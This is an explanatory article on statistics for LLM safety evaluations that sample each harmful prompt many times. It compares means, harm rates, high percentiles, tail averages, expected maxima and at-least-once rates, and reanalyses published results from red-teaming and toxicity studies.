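# High percentiles or average harm: how to report repeated sampling in language model safety evaluations

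## How a safety evaluation turns repeated responses into a harm score

Developers train most public large language models to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive help, and researchers run safety evaluations to test how reliably the models refuse. In the simplest evaluations, researchers send the model a harmful request once and record whether the reply is harmful. But a model can refuse a request nineteen times and comply on the twentieth, so one reply is poor evidence of how it behaves. Some researchers now send the same prompt hundreds or thousands of times.

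Repeated sampling gives evaluators a long list of results to condense into one or two figures, usually including a rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful output from a model. Of these, 66 reported the share of attempts that succeeded and 21 reported harm scores. Another option is to report a high percentile, such as the 95th, which is the score that at most one response in twenty exceeds. Whether readers can see dangers in a high percentile that they would miss in an average depends on what the scores are and where they come from. This is easiest to see by following one prompt through an evaluation.

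### Sampling and scoring

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) sets out the procedure formally. For a given prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could write. The evaluator draws n responses, Y₁ to Yₙ, independently from this distribution, so an earlier refusal does not affect a later response. A judge h gives each response a harm score Xᵢ = h(Yᵢ) between 0 and 1, and the evaluator reports a summary of the scores, M(X₁, …, Xₙ). The paper focuses mainly on "unlearning", where developers try to make a model forget certain information and the score measures how much of it leaks, but it also applies the same steps to harmful requests, where the score measures harm.

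Evaluators have to sample responses because they cannot inspect the whole distribution. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. An evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can compute the probability of any one response, but cannot identify all the harmful responses and add up their probabilities.

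### Why the same prompt gives different responses

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a numerical score, and a decoding rule uses the scores to choose the next token. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses an example vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores of 3, 2 and 0. Ordinary sampling gives each token v a probability proportional to exp(s(v)/τ), where s(v) is its score and τ is the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring token.

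| Decoding rule | Token a | Token b | Token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

Suppose that token a opens a refusal and token b opens an answer. At temperature 1 the answer gets started about one time in four, at temperature 0.5 about one time in eight. Every later token depends on the text so far, so a single early difference can send two responses in opposite directions. (Real models can also change course halfway through, which the toy example leaves out.)

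The last row of the table shows truncation. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the top-p rule, also called nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales what remains. The rule was meant to improve text quality, because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up often enough to derail a text. In the example, a and b together reach 0.965, so setting p to 0.9 removes token c. If a harmful response could begin only with c, a safety evaluation using this setting would miss it no matter how many responses were sampled.

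Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, as sampling does in the limit of zero temperature. It nominally gives one response per prompt, but Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, got three different outputs from GPT-4 for one prompt at temperature 0. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt ran at four temperatures with five random seeds, the numbers that start off the random draws, and a judge labelled every response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Under greedy decoding, the label changed between seeds for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the changes under greedy decoding to rounding differences in the graphics processors and inconsistency in the judge.

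The greedy response is also an unreliable substitute for the average one. Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to a single harmful query from each of three models, and the mean harm was higher than the greedy response's score for all three. A model's most probable reply can be a refusal even when much of the remaining probability is on replies that comply.

A harm distribution depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. Changing the temperature, for example, can change the percentile even if the model stays the same.

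### What the judge's number means

A judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model following written instructions. Judges also use different scales. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found some in use that answer yes or no, some with five levels and some that rate from 1 to 10. The documentation for *strong_reject.evaluate*, StrongREJECT's widely used set of judges, lists some that return only 0 or 1, including one that searches for refusal phrases, and others that return a score between 0 and 1. If a judge answers only yes or no, any percentile of its scores is also 0 or 1, so percentiles are informative only with finer scales.

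The StrongREJECT scale measures how much help a response gives. Souly and colleagues designed it because many earlier judges gave full marks to anything that did not refuse, including vacuous or incoherent text. In the original version a language model decides whether the response refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it was. The two ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is

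(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A response that does not refuse and is rated 4 for specificity (0.75 after rescaling) and 3 for convincingness (0.5) scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0 whatever its other ratings are. Souly and colleagues also trained a small model to give a single grade from 1 to 5, which is rescaled to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A 0 means a refusal or a useless answer, a 1 means as much help as a competent model could give, and the values between mean partial help of varying quality. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this five-step version in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and counted a response as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. *HarmProfile* (2026) describes the StrongREJECT scorer as continuous, so the scorer's name alone does not identify the scale.

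The other kind of score is a classifier's probability. Scholten and colleagues used the classifier released with *HarmBench* (2024), a framework for testing models against harmful requests. It sorts responses into harmful and harmless, and its probability for "harmful" served as the harm score. This scale is finer than StrongREJECT's, but it measures how likely the classifier thinks a response is to be harmful, not how harmful the response is. A StrongREJECT score of 0.5 means that the response helps partway, whereas a probability of 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell whether the response is harmful. That response may be mildly harmful, very harmful in an unfamiliar form, or harmless but full of alarming words. If the probabilities are well calibrated, so that about 70% of the responses rated 0.7 are harmful, for example, their mean estimates the share of harmful responses. The mean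 of StrongREJECT scores does not estimate that share. It also treats the step from 0 to 0.25 as equal to the step from 0.75 to 1, although the first separates useless text from slightly useful text and the second separates good help from complete help.

Judges also define harm differently. Yang and colleagues require a harmful response to be unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for it. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the prompt asked from whether the output could hurt anyone, two questions that are often confused. In one of their examples, a model asked for fake news writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is untrue. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, though a human reader may well consider it harmless. No single rule suits every request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that instructions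 for a harmful activity may have to be correct to be useful, whereas an abusive message can do harm just by existing.

The score does not measure how serious the request is, so full help with plagiarism and full help with a weapon both score 1. It also does not measure how much the response adds to what a person could find anyway. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that somebody with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a 1 on their benchmark shows that the model failed to refuse, not that the user gained a dangerous new ability. Judges also make mistakes, which affect a percentile differently from a mean.

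### Summarising twenty scores

Take an invented case. An evaluator sends one prompt 20 times and scores the responses on the five-step scale. In order of size the scores are:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1

| Summary | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | Sum of the scores divided by 20: 3.5 / 20 | 0.175 |
| Harm rate, counting 0.75 and above as harmful | 3 responses of 20 | 15% |
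| Exceedance probability above 0.25 | 4 responses of 20 | 20% |
| Exceedance probability above 0.75 | 1 response of 20 | 5% |
| 50th percentile (median) | Lowest score that at least 10 responses do not exceed | 0 |
| 95th percentile | Lowest score that at least 19 responses do not exceed | 0.75 |

Mean harm uses every score but does not separate how often harm occurs from how severe it is. The mean for this list is 0.175, a score that no response received or could have received.

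The harm rate records only which side of a threshold each response falls on, so it can depend heavily on where the threshold is set. Wan and colleagues applied different cutoffs to the same set of ratings on a 1–5 scale. Counting a 3 or more as harmful gave a harm rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. The cutoff hardly mattered with another judge, which rated from 0 to 10, because nearly all its ratings were at one end of the scale or the other. The harm rate also depends on what is counted. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* asks authors to state whether a percentage refers to individual answers or to requests with at least one successful answer. The invented prompt has a harm rate of 15% by the first count and 100% by the second, because it is the only request and at least one of its answers was harmful.

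The exceedance probability, written Pr(X > x), is the probability that a response scores above x, which generalises the harm rate to any level x. It is a property of the model's distribution, and the shares in the table estimate it from 20 draws. Another 20 draws would give somewhat different shares.

An evaluator can fix a score and measure how often responses exceed it, or fix the frequency and find the score, which is a percentile. The 95th percentile is the lowest x for which Pr(X > x) is at most 5%. Here that is 0.75, so at least 95% of the responses scored 0.75 or less. The percentile would be the same if the one response that scored 1 had scored anything else above 0.75, which is why some evaluators prefer the highest score in the sample or the average of the worst few.

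On a five-step scale, a percentile also moves in jumps. If one of the two responses at 0.75 had scored 1 instead, the mean would have risen from 0.175 to 0.1875, while the 95th percentile would have risen from 0.75 to 1. Using a classifier's probabilities as scores would usually make the jumps smaller, but the result would be harder to interpret.

### Spread within a prompt and across prompts

All 20 scores above came from one prompt. An evaluation normally uses many prompts, and a model may refuse one every time and answer another every time. Angell and colleagues describe two axes of safety evaluation: the distribution of inputs that draw out harmful outputs, and the distribution of outputs for any one input. They argue that in most existing work, researchers explore the inputs but take only one or a few responses to each.

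"Tail risk" can refer to rare responses to an ordinary prompt or to rare prompts that reliably produce harmful responses. Angell and colleagues call for evaluations to cover tail risks "over both inputs and outputs". They describe earlier work by Wu and Hilton as addressing rare prompts, by estimating how often a randomly drawn prompt produces a particular output from a model that decodes deterministically. Responses to a single prompt don't vary in that case.

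Suppose two models face the same 100 prompts, and a judge scores each response 0 or 1. Model A responds harmfully to each prompt 1% of the time. Model B never responds harmfully to 99 of the prompts and always does to the last. An evaluator who sends each prompt once should expect one harmful response in 100 from either model, and can't tell them apart. With 1,000 responses per prompt, the evaluator can, because model A gives about 10 harmful responses to each prompt while model B gives 1,000 to a single prompt.

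The within-prompt 95th percentile is 1 for model B's bad prompt and 0 for its other 99. It is 0 for all of model A's prompts because only 1% of the responses to each are harmful, even though a user who keeps repeating any of the 100 requests to model A will eventually get a harmful answer. Pooling all 100,000 responses before taking the percentile would give 0 for both models, so it would miss model B's bad prompt too.

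## What a high percentile shows and what it hides

Although a 95th percentile of 0 can coexist with harmful responses, researchers who want evaluators to look at the upper end of the distribution have a serious argument. Applied to repeated sampling, it runs as follows:

1. The responses to a prompt differ widely in harm. Most may be refusals and a few may be detailed help.
2. Severe responses matter more than typical ones.
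3. The mean dilutes the severe responses with all the harmless ones.
4. Evaluators should therefore report the upper end of the distribution, for example the 95th percentile.

The first three steps of the argument are reasonably sound, and they give evaluators a reason to report something about the worst responses. But the 95th percentile can miss the responses that motivate the argument.

### Uneven harm

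If every response to a prompt earned the same score, the mean and all the percentiles would be equal, so a percentile would add nothing. How much the scores vary depends on the model and the prompt, so evaluators have to measure it. The variation can be extreme. Angell and colleagues found requests that drew a harmful response only after 10,000 or more attempts.

Some of the evidence for looking beyond averages concerns variation between prompts. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, and *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) tested models on 700 harmful ones. Both scored one response per prompt, so their results show that harm varies between prompts but not whether it varies between repeated responses to the same prompt.

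### What the mean dilutes

Entesari and Fazlyab prove that a mean can be low even when many cases are bad. They study fine-tuning, further training that can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, but the same arithmetic applies to harm scores. Suppose an evaluator requires a mean score of at most μ and treats any score above τ as unacceptable. A share α of the responses can still be unacceptable if α × τ is less than μ, for example when that share scores just above τ and the rest score 0. If μ is 0.04 and τ is 0.5, nearly 8% of the responses can be unacceptable.

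The mean also gives an upper limit on the share of severe responses. Scores cannot be negative, so if a share α of the responses score τ or more, they add at least α × τ to the mean. A mean of 0.04 rules out more than 8% of responses scoring 0.5 or higher, and more than 4% scoring 1. A mean of 0.0001 rules out more than one response in 10,000 scoring 1. Every severe response adds to the mean, but an evaluator who sees only the mean can't tell a few severe responses from many mild ones.

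It is unclear how often the mean conceals a real difference between models, and in one comparison it concealed little. For each prompt, Abhishek and colleagues combine ratings of bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability into a "cumulative log-risk", then compare its mean over all the prompts with its average over the worst 5%. Ranking the models by the worst-5% average instead of the mean swaps only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose means are 0.46 and 0.45 and whose worst-5% averages are 3.50 and 3.78. Abhishek and colleagues conclude that models with similar means can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their table of results does not support this. Wherever two models' worst-5% averages differ by a factor of two or more, their means differ by a factor of at least 2.8.

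### Whether severe responses deserve extra weight

The mean already counts one response scoring 1 as heavily as two scoring 0.5, or 25 scoring 0.04. Anyone who argues that severe responses matter more is arguing that they should count for more than this. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to defining risk as probability times consequence for a similar reason. That definition equates an unlikely disaster with a likely mishap, which they considered "clearly not the same thing at all". The point is easy to accept for instructions on building a weapon, because 25 responses that each contain a scrap of information may be useless even when combined, while one complete response may be enough.

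An evaluator who thinks a complete answer is ten times as bad as a half-complete one can score them 1 and 0.1 and still report the mean. But the right spacing between scores is hard to establish, and a different spacing can change how models rank by mean harm.

Percentiles largely avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the scores. If an evaluator respaces the scale without changing the order, the same response stays at the 95th percentile and the models keep their ranking. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) sets out axioms for a person who judges every option by the same quantile of its possible outcomes, with judging by the worst case as an extreme version. Ranking models by a percentile is therefore a coherent rule, but not necessarily a cautious one.

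### Three models with the same mean

Take three invented models, A, B and C, that respond repeatedly to one prompt. Each has a mean harm of 0.04.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm scores | Always 0.04 | 0.5 in 8% of responses, otherwise 0 | 1 in 4% of responses, otherwise 0 |
| Mean harm | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 90th percentile | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0 |
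| 99th percentile | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1 |

An evaluator who sees only the mean cannot distinguish a model that always gives a trace of harmful help from one that occasionally gives a complete harmful answer. The 95th percentile shows the harm from model B, whose half-complete answers make up 8% of its responses. But it also makes model C look like the safest of the three, although C is the only one that ever gives a complete answer. C's harmful responses make up 4% of its total, so they all fall above the 95th percentile. At the 99th percentile, C looks worst. At the 90th, B and C both score 0 and A looks worst, although A never gives more than a trace of help.

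An evaluator who gives severe responses extra weight should rank C as the most dangerous. Squaring the scores before averaging them, for example, gives 0.0016 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.04 for C. Other ways of adding weight lead to the same order, and a concept from the study of insurance losses explains why. *On partial stochastic comparisons based on tail values at risk* (2024) describes the "increasing convex order", which ranks one distribution above another only if its tail average is at least as high at every level. (A tail average is the mean over the worst stated share.) The three models pass this test:

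| Tail average over | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% of responses | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Worst 5% of responses | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Worst 1% of responses | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1 |

Whatever share the evaluator chooses, C's tail average is never below B's, and B's is never below A's. C is therefore at least as bad as B, and B at least as bad as A, under any rule that counts each step up the scale at least as much as the step before. The 95th percentile breaks this order by putting C below both of the others. So the premise offered for using the 95th percentile, that severe responses deserve extra weight, is a reason to reject its ranking of these models. Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk (2)*, similarly conclude that, for financial losses, a tail average needs weaker conditions than a percentile does to agree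 with the ranking of a person who maximises expected utility.

Banking regulators have already debated whether to rely on a high percentile. They used to set the capital that banks must hold against market losses by "value at risk", a high percentile of those losses. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) describes how the Basel III accord, an international agreement on bank regulation, replaced this measure with a tail average after the responsible committee had criticised value at risk for its inability to capture "tail risk". *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014), which defends value at risk, concedes that it gives no information about the size of the losses beyond it, and proposes the median of those losses as a remedy. But the median of the worst 5% is the 97.5th percentile. It would be 1 for model C, but 0 for a model that gave complete answers 2% of the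 time and otherwise refused.

The comparison with banking is imperfect, because harm scores have a ceiling and losses may not. If the 95th percentile is 0.9, the responses beyond it can score at most 0.1 more, but if it is 0, they can score anything up to 1. A high value is good evidence of a problem, since at least 5% of the responses score that much or more, but a low value is much weaker evidence of safety.

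### Two readings of one curve

The three models are easier to compare on a graph, with the harm score x on the horizontal axis and the exceedance probability Pr(X > x) on the vertical. Model A's curve stays at 1 until x reaches 0.04, then drops to 0. Model B's stays at 0.08 until x reaches 0.5, and model C's stays at 0.04 until x reaches 1. The rectangle under each curve has an area of 0.04, which is also each model's mean score. The area under the exceedance curve equals the mean for any score that is never negative.

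To find how often responses score above 0.4, an evaluator reads the curve's height at 0.4 on the horizontal axis, which is 0 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.04 for C. To find the 95th percentile, the evaluator looks for the lowest score at which the curve's height is 0.05 or less. That score is 0.04 for A and 0.5 for B. For C it is 0, because C's rectangle is only 0.04 high and never reaches 0.05.

Both readings contain the same kind of information. The 95th percentile is at most x exactly when no more than 5% of responses score above x. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use this fact to extend a method for limiting a model's average error so that it also limits a quantile. Translated to harm scores, their step is to recode each response as 1 if it scores above x and 0 if it does not. The mean of the recoded scores is the exceedance probability. For any level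 β, such as 0.95,

β-quantile of X ≤ x if and only if E[1{X > x}] ≤ 1 − β,

where 1{X > x} is the recoded score and E denotes the mean. Putting a limit on a quantile is the same as putting a limit on the mean of a yes/no loss.

A limit on a high percentile can also be stated as a limit on the share of examples above a threshold. In the main experiments with their fine-tuning method, Entesari and Fazlyab aimed to let no more than 5% of the safety examples worsen by more than 0.1 on their measure of loss. They could have described the same target as keeping the 95th percentile of the increase in loss at or below 0.1.

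So the dispute is more about how much of each score to keep than about whether to use means or percentiles. The ordinary mean uses the full score, while a limit x on a percentile uses only whether the score falls above or below x. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) treats both summaries as weighted averages of all the percentiles. The mean weights them equally, while the 95th percentile puts all the weight on one and, in the paper's description, excludes the worst 5% as outliers. Excluding outliers is sensible when they are a nuisance, but an evaluator who samples a prompt thousands of times is usually looking for them.

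Kaplan and Garrick used curves of this kind to describe accidents, plotting the probability of exceeding each level of damage. They argued that no single number could convey a risk: "It takes a whole curve." Plotting the curve from a list of harm scores takes almost no effort on a computer.

### When the judge gives only a few scores

If the judge answers only yes (1) or no (0), the harm rate determines the whole curve. The 95th percentile is 1 if the harm rate exceeds 5%, and 0 otherwise.

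| Harm rate | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 4.9% | 0 | 1 |
| 5.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |

When each response gets a yes/no score for harm, the 95th percentile shows only whether the harm rate is above 5%. It differs between models with rates of 4.9% and 5.1% but is the same for models with rates of 5.1% and 60%. The harm rate determines every percentile, so there is no reason to report a percentile instead of the rate.

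A five-step scale is only a little better. If scores of 0.75 and above count as harmful, the 95th percentile is 0.75 or 1 when more than 5% of the responses are harmful, and lower otherwise. Suppose one model scores 0.75 in 6% of its responses and another in 60%, and both refuse the rest of the time. Both have a 95th percentile of 0.75, despite a tenfold difference in their harm rates. If the first model's harm rate fell from 6% to 5%, its 95th percentile would drop from 0.75 to 0.

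The percentile can distinguish a score of 0.75 from a score of 1, which this harm rate cannot do. But an evaluator can report the full distribution of scores on a five-step scale by giving the probabilities of scoring above 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Readers could use this four-row table to choose their own threshold and work out any percentile.

If a judge gives nearly all responses a score close to 0 or close to 1, the 95th percentile jumps from near 0 to near 1 when the share of high scores passes 5%, even if the judge can return any number in between. High percentiles also stop being useful for comparing defences when they are all close to the maximum score. Entesari and Fazlyab used a classifier's probability of harm as the score and reported the 90th percentile across prompts for two Qwen models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the higher percentiles were close to 1 for every defence they tested, so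 they reported the median instead.

### Severity without a harm threshold

Percentiles are most useful when scores are spread along the scale. For example, one model's scores might be spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, while a second model refuses half the time, scoring 0, and its other scores are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.7. Both have a mean harm of 0.2, and if the evaluator counts only scores of 0.75 and above as harmful, both have a harm rate of zero. The 95th percentiles do differ, at 0.38 for the first model and 0.64 for the second.

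The best reason to report a high percentile is that it doesn't require a threshold for harm. To calculate a harm rate, researchers must decide in advance which scores count as harmful, and they decide differently. Angell and colleagues set the threshold at 0.75 on a scale of helpfulness, whereas Entesari and Fazlyab set it at 0.4 on a scale of probability. If an evaluator reports a 95th percentile of 0.64, readers learn how severe the response at that point in the distribution is and can decide for themselves whether it is tolerable.

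Entesari and Fazlyab's results include a case where this seems to matter. After they trained Qwen 3.5 4B on safe responses, the share of prompts scoring above 0.4 fell from 43% to 35%, but the 90th percentile rose from 0.707 to 0.738. The model had become safer by the harm rate but slightly less safe by the percentile. The rise is small, and they give no margin of error for it. It may also mean only that the classifier was more confident, since the score is the highest probability it assigned to any category of harm.

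A percentile reflects severity only if the judge measures severity, which StrongREJECT's judges are designed to do and a harm classifier does not. The scores also have to be fine-grained enough for the percentile to change gradually, and severe responses have to be common enough to affect it. Model C meets every condition except the last, so its 95th percentile is 0.

An evaluator who reports a percentile still has to choose a cutoff. The cutoff is a frequency, such as 5%, instead of a score, such as 0.75, but it is just as arbitrary. A frequency means the same thing with every judge, but the result can depend on it just as heavily. An evaluator who had seen the scores of models A, B and C could make any one of them look worst by choosing whether to report the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile.

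## Other ways to summarise the worst responses

Instead of a percentile, evaluators can report the highest score in a batch of responses, the chance that a batch contains a harmful response, the average score of the worst few per cent, or the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The table shows these summaries for models A, B and C from the previous section, which have the same mean harm. A always scores 0.04, B scores 0.5 in 8% of its responses and 0 in the rest, and C scores 1 in 4% and 0 in the rest.

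| Summary | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected maximum of 10 responses | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Expected maximum of 25 responses | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| At-least-once rate in 25 responses, counting 0.5 and above as harmful | 0% | 88% | 64% |
| At-least-once rate in 25 responses, counting 0.75 and above as harmful | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Tail average over the worst 5% | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
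| Mean plus two standard deviations | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

Model C is the only one that ever gives a complete harmful answer. It has the worst result in every row except the 95th percentile and the at-least-once rate with the lower threshold.

### The maximum of k

The maximum of k is the highest harm score among k responses to one prompt. It has a simple relation to the percentiles. Let F(x) be the probability that one response scores x or less. The maximum of k independent responses is x or less only if all k of them are, which has probability F(x)^k. The median of the maximum is the score at which this probability reaches one half, so

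F(x) = 2^(−1/k).

| Responses (k) | Percentile at the median of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 10 | 93.3 |
| 16 | 95.8 |
| 25 | 97.3 |
| 100 | 99.3 |

With 13 or 14 responses, the maximum is about as likely to fall above the 95th percentile as below it. But the maximum tends to rise as the evaluator draws more responses, while the model's 95th percentile stays the same, so a maximum means little to a reader who doesn't know k.

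Researchers usually average the maximum over many batches or prompts, which estimates the expected maximum. For a single prompt, this is a weighted average of all the percentiles, with weight proportional to u^(k−1) on the u-quantile. The worst 5% of the distribution gets 40% of the weight when k is 10 and 72% when k is 25. Because the weights rise steadily towards the worst responses, the expected maximum can't reverse an order that is the same for every tail average. It therefore ranks C above B and B above A for any k greater than 1.

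The expected maximum reflects severity beyond the 95th percentile, but each batch contributes only its worst score, so a batch with one complete answer counts the same as a batch with twenty. When complete answers are common, the maximum is close to 1 for every model and cannot distinguish between them.

### The at-least-once rate

If a response is harmful with probability p, then k independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^k. The at-least-once rate is

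1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a harm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one harmful response (the at-least-once rate) is 22% over 25 responses and 63% over 100. This is the natural figure to report when a user can keep retrying. It is also the expected maximum when the judge answers only yes or no, so it doesn't measure severity beyond the threshold. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5 raises model B's rate from 0% to 88%, well above model C's, although B's answers are only half complete.

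For a single prompt, the at-least-once rate adds no information to the harm rate, since anyone who knows p can calculate it for any k. Averaged over many prompts, however, it can differ between models with the same average harm rate. The two models from the first section both have an average harm rate of 1%, but one spreads its harmful responses evenly over 100 prompts and the other gives them all to a single prompt. For 25 responses per prompt, the average at-least-once rate is 22% for the first model and 1% for the second.

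An evaluator has to find the at-least-once rate for each prompt before averaging, because putting the average harm rate of 1% into the formula would give 22% for both models.

### The tail average and the ED score

An evaluator estimates a tail average by taking the mean of a chosen share of the scores, starting from the worst. In the invented list of 20 scores from the first section, the worst 10% are the two responses that scored 1 and 0.75, so the tail average is 0.875. Every score in the tail affects the result, and the share stays fixed as the sample grows.

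Like the ordinary mean, the tail average depends on the spacing of the judge's scale. With a yes/no judge, the tail average over the worst 5% is 20 times the harm rate until that rate reaches 5%, then stays at its ceiling of 1. It can therefore separate a harm rate of 1% from one of 4%, which the 95th percentile can't do, but it can't separate 6% from 60%.

Scholten and colleagues proposed the Expectation-Deviation (ED) score, which is

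mean + ρ × standard deviation,

where the evaluator sets ρ according to how much risk the application can bear. They used ρ = 2 in their unlearning experiments. They intended it as a quick measure to use while developing a model, and proposed other metrics, with statistical guarantees, for final evaluations. It is very sensitive to rare harm. If 1% of responses score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.01 but the ED score is 0.21.

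The ED score can mislead because the standard deviation reflects scores below the mean as well as above it. A model that gives a complete harmful answer 20% of the time and otherwise refuses has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its ED score is 1. A model that gives a complete harmful answer every time also has an ED score of 1, because its scores have no spread. At 80% the ED score is 1.6, so by this measure a model that refuses one request in five is more dangerous than a model that never refuses. The problem is mild when harm is rare, as in the table above, but becomes serious when harm is common.

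### Toxicity research and the unequal samples

The maximum of k and the at-least-once rate were in use before chatbots that refuse requests became common. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web and had language models continue them. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They reported the expected maximum toxicity over the 25 continuations and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

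Most of the prompts were harmless, but the models often produced toxic text anyway. For prompts the classifier rated non-toxic, GPT-2 had an expected maximum of 0.51, and 48% of these prompts led to a toxic continuation at least once. Gehman and colleagues used the expected maximum to measure how toxic the worst continuations are, and the at-least-once rate to measure how often toxicity occurs. These measures overlap, because the expected maximum also rises when toxic continuations become more frequent. Gehman and colleagues also interpret a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, so a high maximum may reflect the classifier's confidence more than the severity of the text.

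Their results also show that the maximum depends strongly on k. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. Most of the five models they tested passed 0.9 within 1,000 texts.

This matters for their comparison of ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. One of them, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes. It took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 seconds for ordinary GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt with it. They still listed the results beside those of methods with 25, under a caption that gives 25 for all. The main text and the appendix both disclose the smaller number, but neither corrects for it. These are the results for non-toxic prompts, with "further training" meaning extra training on non-toxic documents:

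| Method | Continuations per prompt | Expected maximum toxicity | At-least-once rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25 | 0.51 | 48% |
| GPT-2 with further training | 25 | 0.37 | 23% |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 10 | 0.32 | 17% |

PPLM looks best, but it had 15 fewer chances per prompt to produce something toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, the formula would turn an at-least-once rate of 17% in 10 continuations into 1 − 0.83^2.5, or 37%, in 25. Prompts differ in risk, which makes the increase smaller, because those that have not produced anything toxic in 10 attempts tend to be the safer ones. PPLM's rate over 25 continuations would therefore have been between 17% and 37%. Further training, at 23%, falls inside that range, so the experiment can't show which method was safer. Gehman and colleagues could have made a fairer comparison without generating more text by using 10 of the 25 continuations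 from each of the other methods.

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) later tested PPLM with 25 continuations on 1,000 non-toxic prompts, and its advantage almost disappeared. The expected maximum was 0.520 with PPLM and 0.527 without it, and the at-least-once rates were 51.8% and 52.0%. Going from 10 continuations to 25 could have raised PPLM's rate from 17% to 37% at most, so something else must explain the rest of the rise to 52%. Liu and colleagues also used a larger GPT-2, a retrained classifier and a different truncation rule.

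### Ranking models by their tails

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, built a method for ranking models on tail averages. They borrow two tests from economics. In terms of harm scores, a model has first-order dominance over another if its harm is no higher at any percentile. Second-order dominance compares tail averages instead, like the insurance order in the previous section. Anyone who prefers less harm should accept the first-order ranking, and anyone who is also averse to risk should accept the second-order one.

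They prefer the second test because the percentile curves of different models cross in their data, so the first test often gives no clear order, while the tail averages separate the models better. They also want the ranking to reflect rare failures, and they cite earlier work in finance showing that a percentile agrees with first-order dominance but not, in general, with second-order dominance.

Even tail-average curves can cross, so for each pair of models, Nitsure and colleagues measure how badly one model violates the order, as a fraction of the total squared gap between the two curves. Each curve shows the tail average multiplied by the share it covers. They average each model's violations against all the other models, test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce, and combine the pairwise results into a ranking.

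For their toxicity experiment, Nitsure and colleagues took about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and drew 10 continuations per prompt from each of five models. They scored every continuation with Perspective API on six kinds of toxicity and merged the scores into one number. When they scored the continuations alone, MPT 30B ranked as the least toxic, followed by Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. The first-order test gave the same ranking, so moving from percentiles to tail averages did not change the order on the combined set of prompts. A few places did change when they looked at toxic and non-toxic prompts separately.

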